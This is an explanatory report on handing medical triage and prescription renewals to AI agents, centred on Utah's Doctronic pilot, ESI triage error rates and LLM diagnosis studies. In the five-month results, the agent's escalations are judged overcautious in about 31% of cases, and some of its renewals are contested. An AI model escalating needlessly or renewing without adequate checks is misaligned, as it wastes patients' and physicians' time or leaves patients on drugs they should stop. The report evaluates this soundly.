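# Delegating Medical Triage and Treatment Decisions to AI Agents

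## Triage, treatment decisions and AI agents

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and where they should receive it. Hospitals, telephone advice lines and general practices use it because staff cannot attend to everyone at once at busy times. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) traces the principle of sorting by need alone to Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s who treated the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank.

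Software now does some of this sorting. Basu notes that emergency departments, nurse lines and patient portals use programs that estimate urgency, and that people describe their symptoms to chatbots at night. The newest of these programs are AI agents, which take several steps towards a goal and can use tools such as a patient's record. Developers intend some agents to help with treatment as well as triage. Whether a hospital or a patient should delegate such decisions to an agent depends first on what the decisions are, and they vary more than the word "triage" suggests.

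### What a triage nurse decides

Triage nurses in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale, to rate how urgent a patient's condition is. Emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised it in 1998. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use it.

The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order. The first is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention now. Someone who is unresponsive or in severe respiratory distress is level 1, and treatment starts without waiting for a full set of vital signs. If the answer is no, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, meaning that the patient could easily deteriorate, has become newly confused, or is in severe pain or distress. These patients are level 2, which includes people with signs of a stroke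 and people on chemotherapy who have a fever.

For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the patient will use before a clinician can decide on admission, discharge or transfer. The nurse assigns level 3 for two or more kinds, level 4 for one and level 5 for none. Blood tests count as one resource however many the laboratory runs, and a blood count plus a chest X-ray counts as two. Tablets and prescription refills don't count. The fourth question is about vital signs, and the nurse should reconsider a level of 3, 4 or 5 if an adult has a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%.

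Triage relies on little information: an account of the present illness, a brief focused assessment and the vital signs. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, a study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, triage took 2.4 minutes on average. Vital signs can change the triage level. In one Emergency Nurses Association teaching case, a 57-year-old with a fever and a cough of several days seems at first to have pneumonia or a viral illness, but an oxygen saturation of 90% and a breathing rate of 26 move the patient up to level 2. In another, a 28-year-old whose last period was eight weeks ago has abdominal pain. Her pulse of 120 and blood pressure of 92/50 raise her from level 3 to level 2 because they could mean bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (one implanted outside the womb).

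An ESI level sets a patient's priority but no time limit, whereas the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales specify how soon a physician should see the patient.

### Triage by telephone and in general practice

A telephone nurse cannot look at the patient, listen to the chest or feel the pulse and skin, which are the quickest ways to judge whether a patient is stable. The caller can offer only a description and perhaps a reading from a device at home. The nurse must also decide whether the caller should travel at all, and where to, whereas an emergency department nurse sorts people who have already arrived.

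General practice in England defines triage more loosely still. In *digitally enabled triage*, NHS England defines it as screening each request and directing the patient to the next appropriate step. Clinicians, trained non-clinical staff or an online tool that processes what the patient has typed may do this. Requests arrive by telephone, online and at the front desk, and in *How to improve care navigation in general practice*, NHS England asks practices to allocate care by need instead of first come, first served. Remote triage spread quickly in the pandemic, when NHS England's *Advice on how to establish a remote ‘total triage’ model* (2020) set out how practices could triage every patient by telephone or online tool.

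Urgency also means something different in general practice. The sample flowcharts in *Care navigation and triage in general practice* (2023), from the BMA, the British doctors' union, reserve urgent slots for new problems in patients who are unwell that day and will deteriorate within 24 hours if nobody sees them. In an emergency department, 24 hours would be a dangerous wait for a level 2 patient. A tool's good performance at identifying urgent cases in one setting is therefore weak evidence about its performance in the other.

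### One patient, three decisions

A nurse can complete triage without naming a disease, as another of the Emergency Nurses Association's cases shows. A 45-year-old has had pain and swelling in the left lower leg for two days, since a 12-hour car trip. The vital signs are normal. The nurse sees no need for a lifesaving intervention and no high-risk situation, expects the patient to need two resources (laboratory tests and a scan of the leg's blood vessels), and assigns level 3. That completes the triage decision. If the same patient had arrived with an oxygen saturation of 90%, the nurse would probably have chosen level 2, again without naming a disease.

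Diagnosis means working out what is wrong with a patient. A swollen leg after a long journey suggests deep vein thrombosis, a clot in one of the leg's deep veins, but a torn calf muscle or a skin infection can look much the same. A physician examines the leg and reads the test results to decide which it is.

Suppose the scan shows a clot. The treatment decision is what to do about it, which is usually to prescribe an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting and so raises the risk of bleeding. Someone has to choose the drug, dose and duration based on the patient's kidney function, other medicines, past bleeding and wishes, almost none of which mattered at triage. After the patient goes home, someone must also decide whether to renew, adjust or stop the prescription. Treatment support is help with any of these decisions or with choosing tests.

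The three decisions can fail independently. A nurse can rightly assign level 3 to a patient whose clot the physician then misses. A nurse can also rightly assign level 1 on arrival to a patient with very low blood sugar who goes home the same day. The decisions also differ in how easily staff can correct a mistake. A nurse can raise the level of a patient who worsens in the waiting room, but staff cannot take back a dose the patient has swallowed.

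### From language model to agent

Most of these agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and produces text, including answers and reasoning. Given a description of the swollen leg, an LLM can list plausible causes and suggest a triage level. On its own, it has only that description and what it retained from training, so it cannot look up the patient's last kidney test.

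Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe four things developers add to make an agent: planning, action, reflection and memory. One of their examples is an agent instructed to optimise a patient's anticoagulation, which fits the 45-year-old well. Planning means splitting that goal into steps, such as finding the guideline, assessing the bleeding risk and checking for drug interactions. Action means carrying out the steps with tools. The agent queries the health record, retrieves the guideline, runs a calculation, and uses each result to choose its next step. Reflection means checking the work so far, for instance flagging that the record holds no recent kidney test. Memory means keeping earlier decisions and side effects for the next visit. The clinical scenarios are illustrations, and Dinc and Ardic give no evidence that a working system performs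 this well.

Most of the risk comes from the action component. When an agent only reads a record and drafts a recommendation, the clinician must still act on it, but an agent with permission to place the order can change what the patient takes. Dinc and Ardic would require a clinician's explicit approval for any such high-impact step.

A risk score turns inputs such as age and vital signs into a number or category. Unlike an AI agent, it does not pursue a goal or decide what to do next. Hospitals generally use scores as clinical decision support, meaning software that informs or advises the clinician who makes the decision. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of an AI tool that advises triage nurses. Nurses using the tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care,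 and patients moved through the department faster.

Agents are harder to distinguish from chatbots, because "chatbot" describes how a person uses a system and "agent" describes how it works. A plain chatbot answers each message from the conversation alone. The self-triage chatbot in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* looks the same to the patient but uses three agents. Researchers at the University of California San Diego built it around 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. One agent picks the flowchart that fits the complaint, another interprets the patient's replies to find the next step, and the third puts clinical questions into everyday language. The chatbot then advises the patient to treat the problem at home, book an appointment or seek emergency care. So far the researchers have reported tests on simulated patients.

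The flowchart fixes most of this system's plan in advance, and the system gives only advice. This system has little in common with one that can search a record and renew a prescription, though both are called agents. For a hospital considering either one, what the system can read and what it can do without a person's approval matter more than the label.

### Counting the errors

Undertriage is rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and overtriage is the opposite error. To count either, an evaluator must compare each decision with a reference standard, which is a judgement or outcome treated as correct.

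Take 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are emergencies by the reference standard. A triage tool marks some patients for escalation and leaves the rest to wait, with these results:

| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool escalates | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Tool does not escalate | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the tool escalates, which is 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it leaves alone, which is 760 of 950, or 80%. The tool undertriages the other 5 emergencies and overtriages the other 190 non-emergencies. Its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 patients that it triages correctly, is (45 + 760) / 1,000, or 80.5%.

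A rule that called nobody urgent would be 95% accurate, because it would be right about all 950 non-emergencies, but it would miss all 50 people who needed help. When emergencies are rare, accuracy mostly measures how well a tool handles people who were never in danger. The rarity of emergencies is also why only 45 of the tool's 235 escalations, about one in five, are real, despite its 90% sensitivity.

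Nurses' results show the same effect at scale. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California, all triaged under the version of the scale before the current one. Nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. But they placed only 65.9% of the patients who went on to need a critical intervention in level 1 or 2, so about a third of these patients started out in the middle of the queue or lower.

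The two errors harm different people. Undertriage harms the patient who waits, sometimes permanently. Sax and colleagues found stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs at level 4, and patients in septic shock who needed a ventilator at level 3. By their definitions, about two-thirds of the undertriage may have mattered less clinically. Overtriage usually means some unneeded tests and a bill for the individual, and lost time for everyone else. It can also be dangerous, because the 45 real emergencies in the example share the front of the queue with 190 people who could have waited.

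Reducing missed critical illnesses tends to increase false escalations, and vice versa. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) modelled AI-assisted triage in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*. Their exploratory projections, based on assumed rates, were 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 emergency visits. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many false escalations a department would accept to avoid one miss, and that ratio should set the threshold for escalation.

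### Why the label is partly a judgement

In real triage, no test reveals a patient's true ESI level, so nobody has a definitive list of emergencies like the 50 patients in the example. The Emergency Nurses Association calls the level a "summative clinical judgment", and its teaching cases illustrate this. A 34-year-old with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102, just over the limit, stays at level 3. A 72-year-old with an infected cat bite also has readings outside the limits. Her chronic lung disease would explain them, but the nurse should still move her up to level 2 because her steroids could be masking a serious infection. A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 in a department that routinely takes throat cultures and level 5 in one that does not.

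Less legitimate factors also influence triage. Colleagues press nurses to downgrade patients when the department is full, which the association calls dangerous but not uncommon. Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients after adjustment for other characteristics, and that undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals.

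An evaluator can try to avoid relying on the nurse's judgement by looking at the care patients received after triage, as Sax and colleagues did. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses ranked drugs, procedures and admissions by how critical they were. An algorithm then compared each patient's triage level with the care that followed. When the clinicians reviewed 200 records without seeing the algorithm's results, they agreed with it 96% of the time. The disagreements involved things that are poorly recorded, such as pain and psychosocial difficulty.

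This is careful work, but it still relies on judgement, made at a later point. The algorithm classifies triage decisions in hindsight, and Sax and colleagues concede that it cannot fully allow for patients who deteriorate unexpectedly after triage. It also treats the care a patient received as the care the patient needed. Emergency physicians can differ twofold in the resources they use, so the same patient at the same triage level could count as correctly triaged under one doctor and overtriaged under another.

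A different standard can produce a very different error rate. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* judged ESI levels by whether patients went on to a critical care unit, and by that standard 66.8% were wrong, nearly all of them overtriage. Its patients all had chest pain or breathlessness, which explains some of the difference from the 32.2% error rate in California. But the study also partly judged nurses on the likelihood of discharge, which they are trained to disregard when they assign level 1.

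Anyone who builds or tests an AI triage system faces the same choice. A model trained on the levels nurses assigned will tend to learn their habits as well as their skill, including any tendency to underrate the urgency of certain patients' conditions, while one trained on later care will pick up the habits of the physicians who provided it.

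## What it means to delegate a medical decision

Three months after a scan showed a clot in the left leg, a 45-year-old patient is running out of anticoagulant tablets, and someone has to decide whether to renew the prescription. That decision has five parts. First, someone gathers information, such as whether the patient has bled, takes any new medicines or has had a recent kidney test. Second, someone recommends renewing the drug, changing the dose or stopping. Third, someone with the power to prescribe authorises the recommendation, usually with a signature. Fourth, someone sends the prescription to a pharmacy, where a pharmacist dispenses the tablets. Fifth, someone follows up, which includes noticing a bleed and asking in a few months whether the patient still needs the drug.

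### Five parts, delegated separately

Delegation means giving an agent one or more of these parts, and a hospital can choose to delegate only the first. In FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, the surgeon Jim Hotaling of University of Utah Health describes an AI tool that searched a young patient's long record and flagged three male relatives who had suffered sudden cardiac death before age 40. Hotaling confirmed the history with the patient, who then received treatment for a potentially lethal heart rhythm problem. The tool found the family history, and people did the rest. A single success described at a launch event doesn't show how often such tools miss something.

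Other companies delegate the recommendation as well. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes software from Expect Fitness for women with pelvic floor problems. The software turns questionnaire answers into diagnosis codes and drafts a home exercise plan, which a physical therapist reviews in the initial phase.

Nolla Health, which makes an acne app, is also delegating authorisation. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the app scores a scan of the patient's face, picks one of eight creams or gels and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are sent, and the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after they are sent. Every prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes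 it, so a signature no longer shows who made the decision.

Clinicians handed the acting part to machines long ago, since electronic prescribing software transmits whatever a doctor has signed. Following up is the easiest part to lose. When Doctronic, the company in Utah's best-known pilot, renews a prescription, the doctor who first wrote it gets no alert. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors and that it updates a national database doctors' record systems can consult, but a doctor who doesn't know about a renewal has no reason to look there.

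Triage divides in the same way. An emergency department nurse takes a few minutes to gather the information, choose an urgency level and assign it. The nurse should also reassess patients while they wait. The University of California San Diego chatbot gathers information and makes a recommendation, and the patient decides whether to go to hospital.

Errors made early in a medical decision carry through to the later steps. A physician who authorises a prescription renewal from an agent's summary can catch a bad inference but will struggle to notice that the agent didn't ask a relevant question. Requiring a physician's signature therefore protects the patient less than it seems to if the agent has gathered all the information the physician relies on.

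### Advice, rules and junior colleagues

Clinical decision support leaves authorisation to the clinician, who could in principle have reached the decision without it. Whether a decision has been delegated depends on what the clinician does as well as on what the software is allowed to do. A doctor who approves every recommendation without reading it has delegated the decision, even if the hospital classifies the software as decision support.

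A fixed protocol is different again, because people make the decision in advance. Utah already has one for renewals. Its rules let a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation if the drug is not a controlled substance, the patient is currently taking it and the pharmacy has it on file. The refill may be 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. Anyone can read the rule and predict what will happen. Doctronic's agent also follows guidelines, but it must interpret what patients type about their symptoms and judge whether a case is too complex for it, without a written answer for every case.

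The most favourable comparison for AI agents is with a junior colleague. Senior doctors delegate to trainees every day, including trainees who make mistakes. But a trainee has passed examinations before treating patients, can explain a decision when a senior doctor asks, and can lose a licence for a bad one. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and sit tests for years before they practise.

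An agent can answer questions about its decisions too, but its answers may not give the real reasons. It has no licence to lose, so any sanction must fall on the company or on a clinician. The comparison with a trainee is also weaker because an agent's blind spot recurs in every similar request it handles, while a trainee's affects only that trainee's patients. In addition, a company can alter an agent after a hospital or state has approved it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns that such changes may not get the scrutiny that the original tool received.

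### The Utah pilot

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI. Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, applied to have an AI agent renew prescriptions. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) was signed in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* called it the first known US effort to rely solely on AI for renewals. The contract lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. During that time the agent may authorise renewals for Utah residents, and the state's licensing division will not penalise the company for this.

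The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name and checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed medicines. If that database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a human provider. Otherwise the agent asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests. It also asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then applies clinical guidelines. If a renewal seems appropriate, the prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy with a label showing that an AI system produced it, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch.

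Under the contract, the agent can only renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalate the case to a physician. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and the company also excluded injectables. After a limited number of renewals, patients must see a clinician in person or by video.

Within those limits, the list of about 190 drugs is broad. Many are mild, such as antihistamines and vitamin D, and Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that most are low risk. But the list also includes antidepressants, oral steroids and apixaban, an anticoagulant that the 45-year-old might well be taking. For a clot that followed a long car journey, the right decision at three months may be to stop the drug. The agent cannot do that, so a good outcome depends on whether it recognises that it should escalate the case.

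Authority is to pass from physicians to the agent in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the agent issues renewals itself and physicians review every one afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts of these thresholds differ. Medical Economics (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review both report the first threshold as 250 decisions for each class of drug, which would require far more checking than a total of 250 patients.

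The second phase is the larger step for patients. Physicians still read every case, but they may find a bad renewal after the patient has started the tablets, whereas in the first phase they can stop it. When Utah launched the pilot, Senator Kirk Cullimore said in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that automation would support human judgement and not replace it. That describes the first phase well, but it is a poor description of the third, in which most renewals go out without any physician reading them.

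### The licensing board asks for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot after it had gone live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members sent a letter recommending immediate suspension pending further discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued on clinical grounds that each refill is a reassessment, when someone should check for side effects and new interactions, adjust the dose and ask whether the drug still works. Without that check, they warned, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that the state had not consulted it. Its chair, Alan Smith, told ABC News that officials had essentially informed the members that the pilot was happening and that they had no say.

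The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They listed the exclusions and escalation triggers, and noted that the agent must ask about most of the things the board wanted checked. They also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting. Their main reason for continuing was that a physician was reviewing every refill, so the pilot already met the standard of care.

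That addresses the board's worry about April 2026 but not the one about the third phase, because the pilot is designed to remove the safeguard the officials relied on. The officials did promise that each phase would begin only after the previous one had shown consistent safety, which leaves open how much evidence would be enough.

The state has since given doctors a larger role. By August its AI office had set up a working group with the board. In October the office announced outside evaluators. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that it also announced agreements with the state's two big health systems. Nolla Health met the board before its acne pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Pressure also came from outside Utah in June, when the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members,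 urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### What the agent knows about the patient

Critics also pointed out that the agent does not routinely see a patient's medical record. It has the patient's answers and the Surescripts history, which shows what pharmacies dispensed. For the 45-year-old, that history would show regular apixaban refills, but not declining kidney function or a note from last week's appointment to stop the drug.

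The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considers three responses. The state could require Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or, failing that, to give the patient a free video visit with a clinician. It could require the company to recommend one of these steps, let patients decline, and record their reasons. Or it could change nothing. The Office chose the second option.

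The case against a strict requirement rests mostly on how renewals work elsewhere. In primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and pharmacists issue emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. A strict requirement would hold the agent to a standard that these routes don't meet. It would also exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

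The Office acknowledges that the comparison is weak. An emergency doctor with no records can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Past results also matter most in long-term illness, which is all the agent handles. The Office answers that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, so records would add little for the remaining drugs.

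But the same memorandum proposes that Doctronic should have current lab values before releasing apixaban and two other drugs that prevent clots, and a recent blood chemistry panel before releasing chlorthalidone, a diuretic. For those drugs, the Office has in effect decided that the patient's answers and dispensing history are not enough. The memorandum also proposes set questions about bleeding before each refill of the anti-clotting drugs, and a physician visit at about day 90 to ask whether the patient still needs them. The 45-year-old would then see a doctor at roughly the point when stopping becomes a real option. The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. HealthDay reported in November that the state had dropped two drugs from the list.

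### Five months of results

The state published results from the first five months in May. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The agent escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of the escalations overcautious. For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

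| Agent's decision | Physician's judgement | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Overcautious | 9 |

The agent and the physician agreed on about 85 requests and disagreed on 15. Nine of the disagreements were unnecessary escalations, which take up a patient's time and give a physician extra work, much as overtriage does. The other six were contested renewals, which are closer to undertriage. In the third phase, nearly all of these renewals would go to the pharmacy without a physician seeing them.

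Because most requests are routine, sensitivity is a better guide to safety than the 91% figure. By the first physician's judgement, about 26 in every 100 requests needed a closer look. The agent escalated 19 of them, a sensitivity of 75%, and would have renewed the other quarter.

A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and in most cases disagreed with the first physician's request for more information. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. By that standard, only about two contested renewals per 100 requests remain, and sensitivity rises to 90%. This second review could only improve the agent's results. Fierce Healthcare describes no second review of the renewals that the first physician had approved, which might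 have found mistakes that both the agent and the first physician missed.

Doctronic's own physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate using the information the agent had gathered, so the agreement rates mainly measure the quality of the agent's recommendations given that information. If the agent failed to ask about a side effect, neither the agent nor the physicians would have known about it.

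Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and neither it nor TechTarget gives a number of cases. The contract suggests a rough upper limit, since the first phase was to cover 250 patients and the pilot was still in that phase. If the sample were 250 requests, the six contested renewals per 100 would be about 16 decisions, too few to show how often a rare, serious error occurs.

The state's other safety information is reassuring but early. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its agent and its physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the Office thought were unlikely to harm typical users. The Office did not yet have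 robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

The Office has begun an independent review of the data, but the May percentages are still being cited. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, repeats them and adds that a physician must still approve every renewal. In July, Doctronic had told ABC News that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

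### The argument for fuller delegation

Doctronic and Utah's officials give many reasons for letting the agent renew prescriptions alone. Put together, they amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The agent decides at least as well as the clinician who would otherwise decide.
2. Routine human review of its decisions adds too little to justify the cost.
3. Better or faster decisions improve patients' health.
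4. Someone remains answerable when a decision goes wrong.

If all four premises hold for some kind of decision, requiring a human signature wastes clinicians' time and keeps patients waiting without making care safer. The argument needs every premise. Even if an agent matched physicians perfectly, delegating to it could be a mistake if quick human review caught the few fatal errors, or if faster renewals didn't improve patients' health.

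The first premise requires only that the agent equal whoever would otherwise handle the request, who may be a tired doctor at the end of a long queue. Doctronic supports it by citing the agent's thoroughness and the company's own testing. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a physician, told Politico that the agent makes more checks than a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which is a stronger claim than the premise needs. The company's proposal to the state cites a comparison with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits, where the treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of cases and the leading diagnoses matched in 81%. However, Doctronic's founders are among the study's authors, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term drug.

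The second premise is based on the shortage of clinicians. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of their area. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, one of the state's large health systems, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035. At the five-month rates, moving to the third phase would mean physicians had to read only 32 to 35 of every 100 cases instead of all of them. Those cases would be 28 escalations and a sample of the renewals. The dispute is over whether physician review of the other 65 to 68 was doing any good.

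For the third, the state cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100–300 billion. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, including cases where people cannot afford the drug. Even if that share is right, renewals that arrive in minutes could prevent only some of about 37,500 deaths a year.

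The contract, which preserves injured patients' legal remedies, and Doctronic's malpractice insurance both support the fourth premise, though Mello finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability.

### The case against

Not all opponents of the pilot reject AI in medicine, and the licensing board offered to help find safe ways to introduce it. They disagree with the state most deeply about what a renewal is. Doctronic sees it as mostly administration, a standard set of questions with a predictable answer, while the board sees it as a small consultation, valuable because the doctor occasionally notices that something has changed. On that view, agreement in 91 cases out of 100 does not show that the doctor is unnecessary, because the doctor may be needed in the other nine.

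The two sides also compare the agent with different standards of care. The board describes what a careful physician does at each refill, while the state describes what overworked clinics often do, and both descriptions can be accurate. If the agent matches the hurried clinician but not the careful one, the first premise is true as written, but patients with attentive doctors would still get worse care by switching. Holding the agent to the board's standard could also harm patients with no doctor, whose realistic alternative may be several weeks without tablets.

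Opponents of the second premise can point to the pilot's own data. Physicians held back six renewals in every 100 requests, and about two of those six were still in doubt after a second opinion. That is a small share of requests, but it would affect many people if the service spread to millions. The data don't settle the matter, because asking for another test may not have protected anyone. But they do mean that anyone who wants to remove the review should have to show that the contested renewals were harmless.

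Faster prescription renewals also have a drawback. Patients may resent having to see a doctor to get more tablets, but the appointment is also when someone takes their blood pressure or hears about a new symptom. Easy renewals could keep people on drugs they need as well as drugs they should have stopped, and a count of completed renewals would treat both as successes.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as arriving at an answer. Ordinarily, the person who makes a medical judgement also has to answer for it, which gives them a reason to take care. Insurance can compensate a patient afterwards without giving anyone that reason when the decision is made.

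Mello also warns of scope creep, in which accepting one narrow use quickly leads to much wider ones. Soon after its first approval, Utah allowed Legion Health to renew some psychiatric drugs, though the Utah Department of Commerce describes tighter limits there, with no antipsychotics and immediate escalation for suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. By October it had allowed Nolla's app to start treatment as well as continue it. Oskowitz has told ABC News that he envisions agents ordering tests and interpreting the results, with each doctor managing thousands more patients. Evidence from renewing a familiar drug at an unchanged dose would provide very little support for these wider uses.

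## How accurately agents triage, diagnose and plan treatment

The argument for letting an agent act alone assumes that it decides at least as well as the clinician who would otherwise handle the case. Researchers have tested this separately for diagnosis, urgency and treatment. Models have done best at diagnosing disease from a written record and worse at assigning urgency, which is the purpose of triage. The treatment results are encouraging but come from written cases and simulated patients.

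### Naming the disease at triage

In April 2026 *Science* published a study comparing o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with two attending physicians (doctors who have finished their specialist training). All three read the same electronic records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital and listed possible diagnoses. According to Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial*, a record at triage typically held vital signs, demographic details and a few sentences from a nurse. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. With a sample this small, o1's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 77%.

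In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) had already described the method and reported similar results for 79 patients. Two other attending physicians scored every list without knowing its source. When the researchers asked them to guess the source, both mostly said they couldn't tell.

The model's lead shrank as the records became more detailed. In the 2024 results, o1 was 11 percentage points ahead of the better physician at triage, 9 points ahead once an emergency doctor had seen the patient, and 4 points ahead at admission. Medical Brief reports that in the published version, o1 reached 82% when it had more detail, compared with 70–79% for the physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant.

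One case suggests how such a model could help as a second opinion. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs was getting worse, and the doctors thought the anticoagulants were failing. The model suggested that the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, might explain the decline by causing inflammation in the lungs, which turned out to be correct.

Knowing which disease a patient has is not enough to decide how long they can wait. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency department decisions often centre on triage, immediate management and where the patient should go next, rather than on diagnostic accuracy.

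The scoring was also generous, since a list earned full marks if it contained the right diagnosis anywhere. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview, an earlier release of the model, listed the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time but put it first only 52% of the time. In another experiment, more relevant to triage safety, o1-preview used only what was known at triage and named a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a clinician must not miss. That was not significantly better than the results for attending physicians, trainees or an older model, GPT-4, but the experiment had just 18 cases, so it could have detected only a large difference.

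Independent experts noted further limits of the study in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted that the task was to offer a second opinion, without making real-time decisions or managing patients. The physicians and the model worked from text alone, which probably handicapped the physicians more because they normally see the patient. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that the researchers had not analysed where the model fails. An average of 67% doesn't show whether its errors cluster among elderly patients or people who don't speak English.

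OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so the model was nearly 17 months old when *Science* published the study. Its successors may well diagnose better. The weaker results on urgency came from models from 2025 and 2026, so age does not explain them.

### Assigning a level of urgency

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. Seven models received the age and symptoms of 39,375 patients from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, plus vital signs and level of consciousness where staff had recorded them. The reference standard was the ESI level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned when the patient arrived.

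The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each disagreement carries a penalty equal to the square of the number of levels between the two ratings. For a level 1 patient, a rating of level 2 carries a penalty of 1, level 3 a penalty of 4, and level 5 a penalty of 16. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the penalty expected by chance.

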